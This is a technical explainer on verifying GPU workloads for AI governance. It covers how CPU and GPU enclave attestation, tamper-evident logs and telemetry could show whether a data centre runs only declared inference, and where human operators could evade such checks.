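# Trusted execution environments and compute-based telemetry for verifying GPU workloads

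## What a verifier wants to know about a GPU, and whom it can trust

Compute verification means checking what AI chips are doing without having to trust their operator. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the arithmetic behind modern AI models. Regulators, treaty partners, and cloud providers that rent GPUs to strangers may all want such checks. One approach relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, which is a hardware-isolated region that can prove to an outsider what software it holds. The machine's operator cannot read or alter the code and data inside it. The other approach infers activity from timing, memory latency or power draw, so the outsider does not have to rely on the chip vendor's firmware. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have had enclaves since the H100, but they still lack a trustworthy record of what the chip has done.

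Interest in the subject comes largely from proposals to register or limit big training runs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites the US executive order that required developers, from October 2023 to January 2025, to report runs above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The far stricter draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations, monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and ban concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds such tools, opens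 its list of checkable claims in the essay *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* with the claim that a given set of chips runs only inference and no training.

In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) works through such a case. A company declares that its data centre of 10,000 GPUs only runs inference for a particular set of models, and it backs the declaration with a log. Each entry records that a particular server used model M to produce outputs Y from data X at a particular time. The log replaces the raw material with cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that do not reveal the data behind them. The company is the operator. It controls the machines and their software, and its staff have physical access to the racks. The verifier is the outsider who has to decide whether to believe the log.

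### Inside the machine

A GPU performs the same few operations on many numbers at once, whereas an ordinary processor, or CPU, handles varied and unpredictable instructions. GPUs suit AI models because most of the models' arithmetic is matrix multiplication. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses that put it at over 90% of the operations in large language models. The GPU keeps the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, in its own fast memory. A standard H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory, and an H200 has 141. Data held anywhere else has to cross a slower link, and a verifier can exploit the difference in speed.

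A GPU depends on a host, the server it sits in, which has a CPU, network connections and an operating system. The driver, a program on the host, passes commands to the GPU and brings back results and readings. The GPU also runs firmware, low-level software that the vendor signs and keeps closed-source. Cloud providers usually add a hypervisor, which divides the host into virtual machines that each look like a whole computer to their user. The hypervisor manages the virtual machines' memory, so it can normally read it too.

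Much of the difficulty of verification comes from the way software is layered. A program receives only what the layers beneath it pass up, so whoever controls the driver or the hypervisor can feed false readings to even a correctly working monitoring program, which cannot detect them. A confidential virtual machine, an enclave that holds a whole virtual machine, removes part of the problem by encrypting its memory so that the hypervisor cannot read it.

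### Training and inference

Inference is the use of a finished model. A forward pass runs the input through the weights to produce an output, and the weights stay the same. Each training step also begins with a forward pass, but then a backward pass computes how each weight should change, and an optimiser update makes the changes.

The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about three times as much computation per token (a word or a fragment of one) as inference, and Rahman and Tajdari argue that no disguise can remove this extra computation as long as the model still learns. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the optimiser update is the most recognisable part of training in a GPU's power draw. It draws less power than the phases around it, presumably because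 memory speed limits it.

The three-to-one ratio applies to equal numbers of tokens, so a verifier who does not know how many tokens the data centre actually served cannot use energy alone to distinguish a modest amount of training from a larger amount of inference. An operator can also mix the two. One disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp tried uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of training that updates only a small fraction of the parameters, and fills the time between updates with decoy inference.

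Training may not be the right thing for a verifier to look for. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use the size of the main training run as a proxy for risk, but they acknowledge that future agreements may have to deal with inference or with further training after the main run.

### Accuracy, compliance and completeness

Gloria Z separates three things that the verifier of the 10,000-GPU data centre would have to establish. One is accuracy, which means that the log entries are true: model M produced Y from X, and the job took as much computing as the operator says. To check this, the verifier can have randomly chosen entries rerun under conditions that both sides accept. Overstating a job's computing is as serious a fraud as naming the wrong model, because an operator that logs 1,000 GPU-hours for work that took 900 has 100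 left over for something else.

An accurate log may still describe forbidden work. The second question, policy-adherence, is whether the rules allow model M and whether the required safeguards, such as filters on user input, were active.

Completeness is assurance that no significant computing took place outside what the operator declared, and Scher and Thiergart describe a method for it called compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms as many entries as it can, and the rest is subtraction. With N chips over T hours, and confirmed jobs that took h₁, h₂ and so on in chip-hours, the unexplained remainder is

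N × T − (h₁ + h₂ + …)

and the operator has made its case only if this remainder is too small for a violation. The margin is thin. Over 100 days, 10,000 GPUs supply 24 million GPU-hours. If one per cent of that goes unexplained, the remainder is 240,000 GPU-hours, and at 10¹⁵ operations per second per GPU this comes to about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, just short of the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴. Gloria Z offers the same estimate as a rough one, and training seldom reaches a chip's full rated speed, so the real figure would be somewhat longer than 100 days. Still, a verifier who can account for 99% of this data centre has not ruled out a prohibited run.

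*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem of undeclared computing into two tasks: accounting for all use of the known data centres, and establishing that there are no hidden ones. Readings from monitored GPUs can help only with the known data centres, so finding hidden ones depends on chip registers, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence services.

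### Who controls each reading

An attestation is a signed report of measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of firmware, software and configuration that the hardware records at start-up. The signature traces back to a secret key inside the chip, which the vendor certifies. The operator's machines pass the report to the verifier but cannot alter it without invalidating the signature, so the vendor controls this evidence through the hardware key and start-up code that form the root of trust. Gloria Z concludes that anyone who obtains such a key, or can certify one, can in principle issue valid reports about software that never ran, without possessing the chip. A genuine attestation also covers only one enclave. The hypervisor can start a second virtual machine on the same host, with a different model and no monitoring, and the first one's report would not show it. *Hardware-Level Governance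 of AI Compute* (2026) classes enclave-based attestation of AI workloads as still needing research and development before governance could depend on it.

Built-in counters are readings that the GPU supplies through the vendor's firmware and driver. Rahman and Tajdari use nine of them, sampled once a second through NVIDIA's management library, NVML: how busy the GPU and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction over the link to the host. Collecting them adds almost no overhead and exposes neither weights nor training data. But the operator controls the software that reads them. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could invent the values, or replay those of a permitted job while a hidden one runs, and no improvement in the analysis would reveal it.

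In compute-based telemetry, the verifier sends the GPU a challenge, such as a large matrix multiplication or a hash over data that should be in GPU memory, and times how long the result takes to come back. A late result suggests that other work is competing for the GPU or that the data has moved somewhere slower. The verifier chooses the challenge and keeps the time, but the challenge runs on a machine the operator controls. Monfared and colleagues also propose a numerical fingerprint to identify the model of GPU that did the work, but not the individual GPU. They present their timings as heuristic indicators and have not measured how often the timings would miss hidden work or raise a false alarm.

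Physical side channels are traces of computation, such as current draw, that the verifier measures with its own instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the supply cables of an H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second, whereas NVML readings update some tens of times a second. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trusts such a probe on the condition that the verifier owns and controls it and the operator, who may run any software on the GPU, cannot physically interfere with it. This condition is demanding because it requires physical access to the hardware and, Gargiulo and Kulp expect, continuous on-site monitoring. A meter for a whole building would be less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) explores that option, but with synthetic power traces because real ones were unavailable. In either case,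 the operator still chooses the workload and can try to shape it so that the current looks like that of permitted work.

### Which parts of the machine to believe

Monfared and colleagues distinguish four settings by what the verifier can trust in the host and in the GPU.

| Host | GPU | What the verifier has to work with |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted | Untrusted | Ordinary remote attestation fails, since the operator may have modified or virtualised either side. Delays in the answers to challenges may still be informative. |
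| Runs an enclave | Untrusted | A protected place to generate challenges and log the answers. The GPU remains an opaque device. |
| In confidential computing mode | In confidential computing mode | Confidential workloads and some sealing of readings, but no guaranteed control of firmware or accounting of resources. |
| Trusted, for example tamper-resistant | Untrusted | The host can issue challenges itself and obtain coarse readings from the GPU's delays. |

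NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends a confidential virtual machine's protection to the GPU. It is the best a verifier can get from the vendor's own security features, but it does not account for resource use, which completeness requires. The inference-only data centre fits this third row if the verifier trusts the chip makers and thinks the operator is unlikely to break the protection. If the verifier doubts either, the data centre belongs in the first row, the case that Monfared and colleagues mainly study. The table does not cover a current probe, because the probe's reading passes through neither the host nor the GPU.

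### Tenant and operator as adversaries

Rahman and Tajdari consider two kinds of evader. One is a cloud tenant, which rents GPU time and controls only its own programs, not the host's operating system, hypervisor or hardware. The cloud provider is then the verifier, and it can read the counters through software that the tenant cannot alter. The tenant therefore cannot forge the readings, but it may disguise training as inference or split a large run among several providers so that each share stays below a reporting threshold. Providers can catch such splitting only if each can recognise training on its own machines.

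An operator that owns the hardware is harder to deal with because it controls all the software that the counter readings pass through. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results apply to this case only if a hardware mechanism stops the operator from disabling or altering the counters and from sending the monitor fake readings. Current GPUs do not meet that condition. According to Monfared and colleagues, a host with sufficient privileges can reset, forge or suppress the readings.

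Confidential computing was designed to protect an honest tenant from a cloud provider who might snoop or cut corners. In AI governance, the tenant and the operator may be the same company or may collude, in which case neither has a reason to expose the other. Keeping the operator out of the tenant's data then doesn't help the verifier, who needs the enclave's other function, proving what software is running.

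Scher and Thiergart assume an even tougher opponent, a well-resourced state, and suggest reading their work as an answer to how the United States and China could check on each other. The state has the machines in its possession, and Gloria Z adds that it may also have leverage over the chip vendors. She therefore thinks it probably unacceptable to rely only on vendors based in the country under inspection. For example, a Chinese inspector in an American data centre would be relying on certificates from NVIDIA, which is under American jurisdiction.

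## How an enclave proves what software is running on a GPU

A GPU cannot form a complete enclave by itself. It takes its code, data and commands from the host, so NVIDIA's confidential computing mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. The verifier therefore needs two signed reports, one from the CPU and one from the GPU, and some assurance that both come from the same server. In the inference-only data centre, each server would have to pass this check before the verifier had reason to believe its log entries.

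### The enclave on the CPU

The host can use either AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's design from the hardware up and reports that other vendors' designs differ mostly in naming and firmware details.

AMD puts a small separate processor, the Secure Processor, on the same chip as the CPU cores. When a confidential virtual machine starts, the Secure Processor generates a random encryption key for it and loads the key into the memory controller, the circuit that handles all traffic between the CPU and its memory chips. The controller encrypts the virtual machine's data when writing it to memory and decrypts it when reading it back. The hypervisor never holds the key. The hardware also encrypts the virtual machine's registers, the CPU's working storage, each time control passes to the hypervisor.

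Encryption stops the operator from reading memory but not from tampering with it. The hypervisor still controls which physical page backs each address the virtual machine uses, so it could put back an old page or swap in a different one. SEV-SNP counters this with a table that records which virtual machine owns each 4-kilobyte page and at what address the page belongs. The hardware checks the table whenever the virtual machine uses its private memory. If the hypervisor has reassigned a page, the virtual machine has not approved the new entry, and the next access raises a fault instead of returning the wrong data. The verifier needs this protection as much as the tenant does, because if the operator could rewrite memory unnoticed, proof of what the machine started with would not show what it was running later.

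That proof begins while the virtual machine is loading. The Secure Processor goes through the initial memory page by page and folds each page into a running hash, the launch digest:

dᵢ = SHA-384(dᵢ₋₁, SHA-384(contentsᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the digest after page i, and SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Because each step includes the previous digest, altering one byte, moving a page or loading two pages in the opposite order changes the final digest. In a typical launch, the digest covers the virtual machine's firmware, the Linux kernel and its command line, the initial ramdisk (a small file system that the kernel uses first) and the CPU's initial state. It does not cover files on disks that the machine mounts later, or code that it downloads.

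An outsider can trust a hash only if the right key has signed it. AMD fuses a secret into each chip during manufacture, and the chip derives a signing key from that secret and its firmware versions. The derivation is one-way, so someone who learned the key for one firmware version could not compute the key for another. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key for the processor family, which signs the certificate for the individual chip. The verifier should keep its own copy of the root certificate, because an attacker on the network could replace a downloaded one.

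The chip's certificate normally identifies the physical processor, but AMD also offers cloud providers a different signing key whose certificates omit the identity. Both kinds of certificate prove that a report comes from genuine AMD hardware, which may be enough for a tenant. A verifier who is counting machines also needs the identity, because without it one server could produce reports that appear to come from several.

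The signed report is about a kilobyte long. Besides the launch digest, it contains firmware versions, security settings and a 64-byte field that software in the virtual machine can fill with any data. The verifier sends a random number, or nonce, which the virtual machine places in this field before the Secure Processor signs the report. An old report then fails the check because it contains the wrong number. The same field can hold a hash of the public key for the verifier's encrypted connection, which shows that the connection ends inside the enclave rather than in a program run by the operator.

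WhatsApp nearly launched an enclave service without a nonce, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). The service uses AMD and NVIDIA enclaves to run AI features, such as message summaries, on messages that WhatsApp's owner, Meta, is not supposed to be able to read. In the version the security firm audited, the enclave's report contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the client. An attacker who broke into one enclave once could have kept its report and connection keys and used them indefinitely to run a fake server anywhere. Meta has since tied every report to a random value from the client's connection.

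Even a fresh report with a valid signature only shows that genuine hardware produced it. The verifier still has to compare the digest with an expected value, which someone must have computed in advance from the same software. Every build of that software must therefore be identical to the byte, since even a different timestamp inside one compiled file changes the digest. AMD also lets the software's owner sign the expected digest before launch. The Secure Processor then aborts the launch if the image differs, and later reports contain a hash of the signer's key. A regulator could in principle approve software images this way and look for its own key in the reports, although the operator could still launch other machines without approval.

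### Starting the GPU in confidential computing mode

NVIDIA publishes overviews of its enclave but keeps most of the firmware closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the rest on a server with AMD SEV-SNP and H100 GPUs, one of which they assigned to a confidential virtual machine. They added tracing code to the open-source parts of the driver, intercepted its messages to the GPU, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents. They are confident about what passes between the driver and the GPU, but less sure which of the GPU's internal processors does what.

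The operator turns the mode on with a setting in permanent memory attached to the GPU, and the setting takes effect at the next reset. The GPU then starts its security processors one after another, beginning with the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). Code in the FSP's read-only memory checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware. On boards with an external security chip, that chip also checks the signature.

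The GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU, starts next. Its firmware comes with the driver, which places it in ordinary host memory, where the operator could alter it. The FSP guards against this by copying the first piece of the firmware and checking its signature before letting it run. That piece then copies the much larger remainder into GPU memory and checks it too. According to an NVIDIA engineer whom Gu and colleagues cite, the GSP then starts SEC2, a processor that checks and decrypts commands and data for the enclave. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, add that the hardware blocks changes to loaded firmware until the next reset.

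So as long as the signature checks hold, an operator cannot install home-made firmware that signs false reports. But the verifier cannot inspect the firmware that NVIDIA signed. Public sources are also inconsistent about which processor switches the mode on and produces the attestation. It is the FSP according to an NVIDIA talk, but SEC2 according to the patents. Gu and colleagues argue that this does not affect security, because the user has to trust both processors anyway.

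Once the GSP's first firmware is in place, the GSP and the driver in the confidential virtual machine need keys that the host does not know. They agree on these keys through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard by which devices authenticate themselves and set up secure sessions. Its core is a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each side picks a private random number and sends the other a value computed from it. Each side then combines its private number with the value it received to compute the same secret, which an eavesdropper who saw both values cannot feasibly compute.

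The two sides derive all the session keys from this one secret. Gu and colleagues counted six keys for traffic with the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines, the circuits that move data in and out of GPU memory. Each of an H100's eight logical copy engines has four keys, because the driver and ordinary programs use separate keys for each direction of traffic. The exchange gives privacy, but attestation is needed to show that a genuine GPU is at the other end.

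### Protected memory, the staging buffer and the firewall

The GPU keeps confidential code and data in a part of its memory that NVIDIA calls the compute protected region. The data there is not encrypted while the GPU works on it, so its secrecy depends on blocking outside access. Once a compute engine has accessed the protected region, the hardware raises a fault if that engine tries to access unprotected memory. A program on the GPU therefore cannot simply write the model's weights where the host could read them. Copy engines can move data across the boundary, but they encrypt data leaving the region and decrypt and check data entering it.

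Between the CPU and the GPU lies the PCIe link, which the operator may be able to tap. The GPU also cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly. A block of model weights therefore travels through a staging buffer, a piece of shared host memory that the virtual machine, the GPU and the hypervisor can all read:

1. Software in the confidential virtual machine encrypts the block in private memory with a session key.
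2. It copies the ciphertext into the staging buffer.
3. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext over the PCIe link.
4. The copy engine checks that nobody has altered the block and decrypts it into the protected region.

Results come back by the same route. The cipher, AES-GCM with a 256-bit key, attaches a tag that the receiver recomputes with its own copy of the key, so an altered block fails the check. Both ends also keep a counter that changes the encryption of each message. Identical blocks therefore look different in the buffer, and a block that the operator resends fails the check because the receiver's counter has advanced. Newer GPUs can avoid the staging buffer if the host supports encryption on the link itself.

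The evidence for this route is stronger for the driver's own transfers, which Gu and colleagues could follow, than for users' data and code. CUDA, the NVIDIA platform through which ordinary programs use the GPU, transfers these in closed software. The researchers saw CUDA fetch the session keys but had to infer how it used them.

Encrypting the link would achieve little if the operator could reconfigure the GPU from outside. A host administrator can normally read and change the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings and status, through a window of addresses on the PCIe link. Confidential computing mode puts a firewall in front of that window and blocks the host's access to the protected region. To see how much the firewall hides, Gu and colleagues read the H100's 16-megabyte window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, once with the mode off and once with it on.

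| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The 99.78% figure overstates the firewall's effect, since most of those addresses returned errors or zeros even with the mode off. The drop in non-zero values, from roughly 333,000 fields to 1,042, is a better measure. NVIDIA has not documented what the remaining fields do, and Gu and colleagues ask it to explain why they have to stay open. Their program only read the registers, so it did not test which ones the host could still change.

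The firewall benefits both the tenant and the verifier, but it blocks any monitoring program the verifier might have run on the host. NVIDIA also turns off the GPU's performance counters in this mode, so evidence about the workload has to come from software inside the enclave.

### One attestation, from the verifier's side

By this stage the GPU has checked its own firmware, but the verifier has no proof of this yet. The program that collects and checks the proof can run inside the confidential virtual machine or as a remote service. Gu and colleagues traced the procedure on their H100.

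The program first obtains a chain of five certificates, each containing the public key that checks the signature on the one before. The first is the attestation certificate, which contains the key for checking the GPU's report. The second is for the device identity key, which NVIDIA burns into each chip at manufacture and which signs the attestation certificate. The third, fourth and fifth are NVIDIA's provisioner, model and root certificates. The GPU supplies the first two certificates and the driver supplies the other three. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the program discards the root it receives and uses its own copy.

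The GPU derives its attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of firmware that loads early in start-up. If that firmware changes, the key changes too, and the old certificate no longer matches it.

The program then queries an online NVIDIA service to check whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. NVIDIA can revoke a GPU's certificate if its keys have leaked, for example. Like the report, the service's response needs protection against replay, because an operator could otherwise keep presenting a favourable response from before the leak. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* therefore lists a separate check that the nonce in the response matches the one in the request.

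If the chain passes, the program requests the report. The GPU includes the verifier's nonce and signs the whole report with the attestation key, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. Another block of data identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The records do not capture the complete state of the GPU, because hashing every register and all of its memory would be impractical and nobody could predict the correct result.

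To check the hashes, the program uses the version information to download two files of reference values from NVIDIA, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. NVIDIA calls these files reference integrity manifests. Each has its own signature and certificate chain, which the program checks against another locally stored root. The program then compares every record with the allowed values in the manifests, and a single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

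A match shows only that the GPU agrees with the reference values NVIDIA published for that version, not that the version is safe. An old release with a known flaw can match all of its reference values, so the verifier also has to set a minimum version. Gloria Z recommends treating deployments on older firmware as insecure as soon as a patch for a vulnerability comes out.

After all the checks have passed, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the GPU runs CUDA programs only after this switch. But the confidential virtual machine has full authority to configure the GPU, so modified software there might skip the checks and declare the GPU ready anyway. A remote verifier therefore needs to either check the GPU's report itself or confirm from the CPU's launch digest that the virtual machine runs software that checks it. A model's owner can add a safeguard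 by keeping the weights encrypted and releasing the key only after verifying the reports.

Intel (2026) gives a sample result from its attestation service, Trust Authority, for a server with Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100's. The result lists an identifier for each GPU and the outcomes of several checks: the nonce matches, the signature is valid, no certificate has been revoked, secure boot is on, debugging is off, and the measurements agree with the reference values for driver 590.48.01. It includes nothing about the programs that the GPU ran. The verifier of the 10,000-GPU data centre could use the identifiers to check each GPU against a register.

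### Joining the two reports

A GPU can produce a valid report whatever software the host is running, including a training program. It would keep a forbidden training run as confidential as permitted inference. Intel therefore describes attestation of the GPU alone as incomplete and recommends a combined procedure. Trust Authority itself checks the report from Intel's TDX, sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's verification service, and puts both outcomes into one signed result. Each request can cover up to eight GPUs, so checking the whole data centre once would take at least 1,250 requests.

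This arrangement depends on NVIDIA's verification service at every round, and if that service is down, Trust Authority issues no result. Intel also offers a verifier that runs locally, which removes the dependence on that service. But the local verifier still fetches data from NVIDIA to determine which firmware is good and which keys are still valid.

An operator could also present valid reports from two different machines, such as the CPU report of an approved server and the report of a GPU in another rack. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a way to link the two reports. Software in the confidential virtual machine collects the GPU's report and places it in the user-data field of the CPU's report, so the CPU's signature covers both. On AMD's hardware, this field holds only 64 bytes, so the software can insert a hash of the GPU's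 report instead.

The link is only as reliable as the software that creates it. If that software accepted a GPU report from elsewhere, the CPU would still sign the combination, so the launch digest has to show that the virtual machine started with a program that communicates with its own GPU and checks it. Gloria Z gives the example of Tinfoil, a private AI inference company. Tinfoil's measured boot program runs before anything else, obtains the reports of the attached GPUs, and adds the outcome to the report that the CPU signs.

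Developers can overlook the GPU entirely. According to *Writing Help*, from the German technology site heise online, auditors of WhatsApp's system at first found no security checks on the NVIDIA GPUs.

### When the launch measurement is incomplete

All of this assumes that the launch digest covers everything that affects what the software does. An operator who can change the software's behaviour through something the hardware did not measure does not need to break a hash function or steal a key, because the digest stays the same and the report remains valid.

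Trail of Bits found two such gaps in WhatsApp's system. After the hardware took its measurement, the system loaded files with environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. One of these, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load extra code into a program. A malicious insider at Meta could have used it to insert code that copied every message to another server. The measurement also left out the ACPI tables, which the hypervisor uses to describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. Forged tables could have introduced fake devices with access to any part of the virtual machine's memory. Meta now restricts the variables and uses a custom bootloader to check the tables. The audit found 28 issues in all, eight of them high-severity. Trail of Bits attributes them to the implementation rather than to enclaves themselves, but expects other deployments to repeat them.

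Meta wanted to protect its users from its own insiders, but in the inference-only data centre, the operator may have written the software and may be looking for gaps in what is measured. For example, the approved image might contain a program that logs every job, but reads from an unmeasured file whether logging is on. The operator could then turn logging off by changing one word in that file, and the digest would still match. The GPU driver holds the session keys, so if the virtual machine loads it from an unmeasured disk, the operator could also substitute a version that leaks them.

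The usual remedy is to measure a small amount of software that checks everything loaded after it. The launch digest covers the kernel's command line, so the command line can include the hash of a configuration file or an entire file system. Measured code can then reject a file or file system that doesn't match its hash. Tinfoil's boot program enforces a configuration file this way.

Model weights need the same treatment, since they too normally arrive after launch. A log entry about model M can be trusted only if measured software has hashed the weights and confirmed that the hash matches M's. Gloria Z warns that the hashing is easy to get wrong. If the scheme does not fix the order of the values, perhaps to conceal the model's architecture, two different models might have the same hash. And if the software hashes the weights before converting them to a more compact number format, the hash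 does not cover the model that runs.

### What a valid report establishes

If both reports are valid and fresh, they belong together, and the launch measurement has no gaps, the verifier knows that the server contains a specific, genuine NVIDIA GPU with known firmware and confidential computing mode turned on. The verifier also knows that the virtual machine controlling the GPU started with a specific set of software on a genuine AMD or Intel CPU. This is much stronger evidence than an operator's promise, but it assumes that the chip makers are honest and that nobody has attacked the hardware.

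The launch digest describes the software at startup, so it does not prove that the same software is still running. An attacker who later exploits a flaw in the kernel leaves the digest unchanged. An operator could also wait for the check to finish, reset the GPU, and run something else in ordinary mode until the next check. The reset would end the approved session by destroying the session keys and wiping the protected memory, but a verifier who checks once a day would not see that.

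A correct digest identifies the program but does not show that the program obeys a rule. To establish that, someone still has to read the source code and confirm that the measured image was built from it. A standard machine-learning framework can both train and run models, so proof that a server started with one rules out very little. Gloria Z therefore favours a stripped-down image with no remote login, command shell or package manager. This leaves fewer ways to introduce new instructions after launch, so the launch digest is better evidence of what the server did later.

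Neither report has a field for the amount of computing a GPU has done, so reading the source code does not help determine it. A GPU that was idle all week would produce the same measurements as one that ran at full load.

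## What an enclave would need to record GPU use

An attestation report can at least identify a program that counts the work. In the inference-only data centre, each server could run attested software that logs every job, without any new hardware. Engineers could also protect the GPU's own counters from the operator, or build in a meter that stops the GPU when an allowance runs out.

### A log kept by attested software

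Gloria Z suggests that the inference software record the details and resource use of each job and add a summary to a tamper-evident log at regular intervals. In a common design for such logs, each entry contains a hash of the previous one. Rewriting an old entry then changes every hash after it, and a verifier who has kept a recent hash will notice. Without that hash, the verifier could fail to notice that the operator had cut entries from the end.

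Besides the hashes of the model, input and output, each log entry needs to include the amount of computation. The software has to estimate this because confidential computing mode turns off the performance counters. In an ordinary language model, a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations on a million tokens. A GPU rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second could in theory finish in 140 seconds, but in practice it takes longer. A log that counted only operations would not account for the extra time, so for completeness it makes more sense to log how long each job occupied each GPU.

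The hardware need not sign every log entry. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the company EQTY Lab's approach for training. The hardware keys of the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start, together with a temporary session key. The session key then signs any code or data that the machine loads later. The same kind of key could sign the entries in an inference log.

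An auditor would start with the two attestation reports, which show that genuine hardware loaded the approved logging software and signed the session key. The auditor would then check that each entry is signed with the session key, that the hash chain is unbroken, and that each model's hash is on the permitted list. These checks don't require access to the weights or users' data. To confirm that a job ran as described, the auditor would also need either the code and data behind the hashes or a rerun of the job.

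Petrie and Aarne expect early versions to give auditors detailed logs to check by hand, which would take skilled engineers a lot of time and might expose trade secrets. Later versions could run the check inside the enclave and release only a signed certificate that the workload passed. For training, they describe storing hashes of GPU memory taken at random moments. The developer later produces the matching snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how one led to the next. A regulator could leave these records with the operator and ask for them only after an incident, as investigators do with an aircraft's flight recorder.

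### Computing outside the log

Even if every entry in the log is true, the verifier could miss a training run. The logging software cannot detect a second virtual machine on the same host, because enclaves are isolated from each other by design. The operator could train on that second machine with a GPU that has never attested, or with one that the first virtual machine released between two checks.

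Gloria Z worries that the log might show every GPU fully occupied with permitted work while 1% of the computing goes elsewhere. For 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, that 1% is 10¹⁷ operations a second, enough to reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about 116 days. At 40% of rated speed, a more realistic figure for training, it would take about 290 days. But the draft treaty also requires monitoring of runs above 10²² operations, which the missing 1% would pass in 28 hours at full speed. To keep the unexplained computing below 10²⁴ operations over a year, the verifier would have to account for about 99.7% of the data centre's capacity.

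The missing 1% could be 100 GPUs that never attest, or all 10,000 GPUs for 14 minutes a day. The verifier needs a complete register of GPUs to detect the first case, and needs to know that no GPU left the approved software between checks to detect the second. Gloria Z raises the possibility of requiring every chip in the building to attest to the logging software, which would deal with both cases if the checks left no gaps. The verifier would then have to count any GPU time without valid evidence as unexplained. This would be harsh on an honest operator whose GPUs break down. If 1% of them were out for repair at any time, the unexplained time would already be as large as in the example, and the verifier would have to inspect the broken GPUs to reduce it.

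Petrie and Aarne point out that an enclave makes records harder to falsify but does not stop a developer from running other software without logging. They think enclaves may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat the system. For verification between states, they see enclaves as a stopgap, preferably combined with tamper-evident hardware, extra sensors and intelligence work.

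### Counters that the operator cannot forge

Counters avoid part of this problem because they belong to the GPU, not to a virtual machine. A second virtual machine that uses the GPU raises its power draw and temperature just as the first one does. But the readings reach the verifier through software that the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari set out three requirements for relying on them against an operator who owns the hardware:

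1. **A tamper-resistant read path.** The monitoring program must read the counters from a source that the operator cannot alter, such as an enclave at the boundary of the GPU's firmware, or firmware that secure boot has checked.
2. **A signed channel.** A key rooted in the hardware must sign the readings on their way to the verifier, so that nobody can substitute those of a permitted job. The verifier's nonce and a limit on how fast readings may arrive guard against replay of old ones.
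3. **Attested monitoring software.** Attestation must cover the program that processes the readings and the weights of the classifier that decides whether they look like training. An operator could otherwise install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

Engineers know how to do the second and third, since both use the same methods as ordinary attestation. The read path is harder, and the other two depend on it, because a signature can show that a reading hasn't changed since it was signed but not that the reading was real.

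Compute accounting also needs a running total of operations. The nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari use don't provide one, though they help to tell what kind of work a GPU is doing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100 already has performance counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between GPUs. But NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and anyone with access to the firmware's interfaces can reach them.

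*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, describes how GPU counters would have to change. Users can reset today's performance counters. A secure meter would only go up, except when it is reset on agreed occasions such as the renewal of a licence. It would also have to keep its value when the power goes off. Flash memory does that, but it is too slow to record every operation and would wear out if constantly rewritten. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the count in fast memory and copying it to flash about once an hour, with a capacitor to power a last copy if the electricity fails. Without the capacitor, an operator could cut the power just before each copy and erase most of an hour's work from the record. Another option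 is to round the count up at every start, so that cutting the power uses up some of the operator's allowance.

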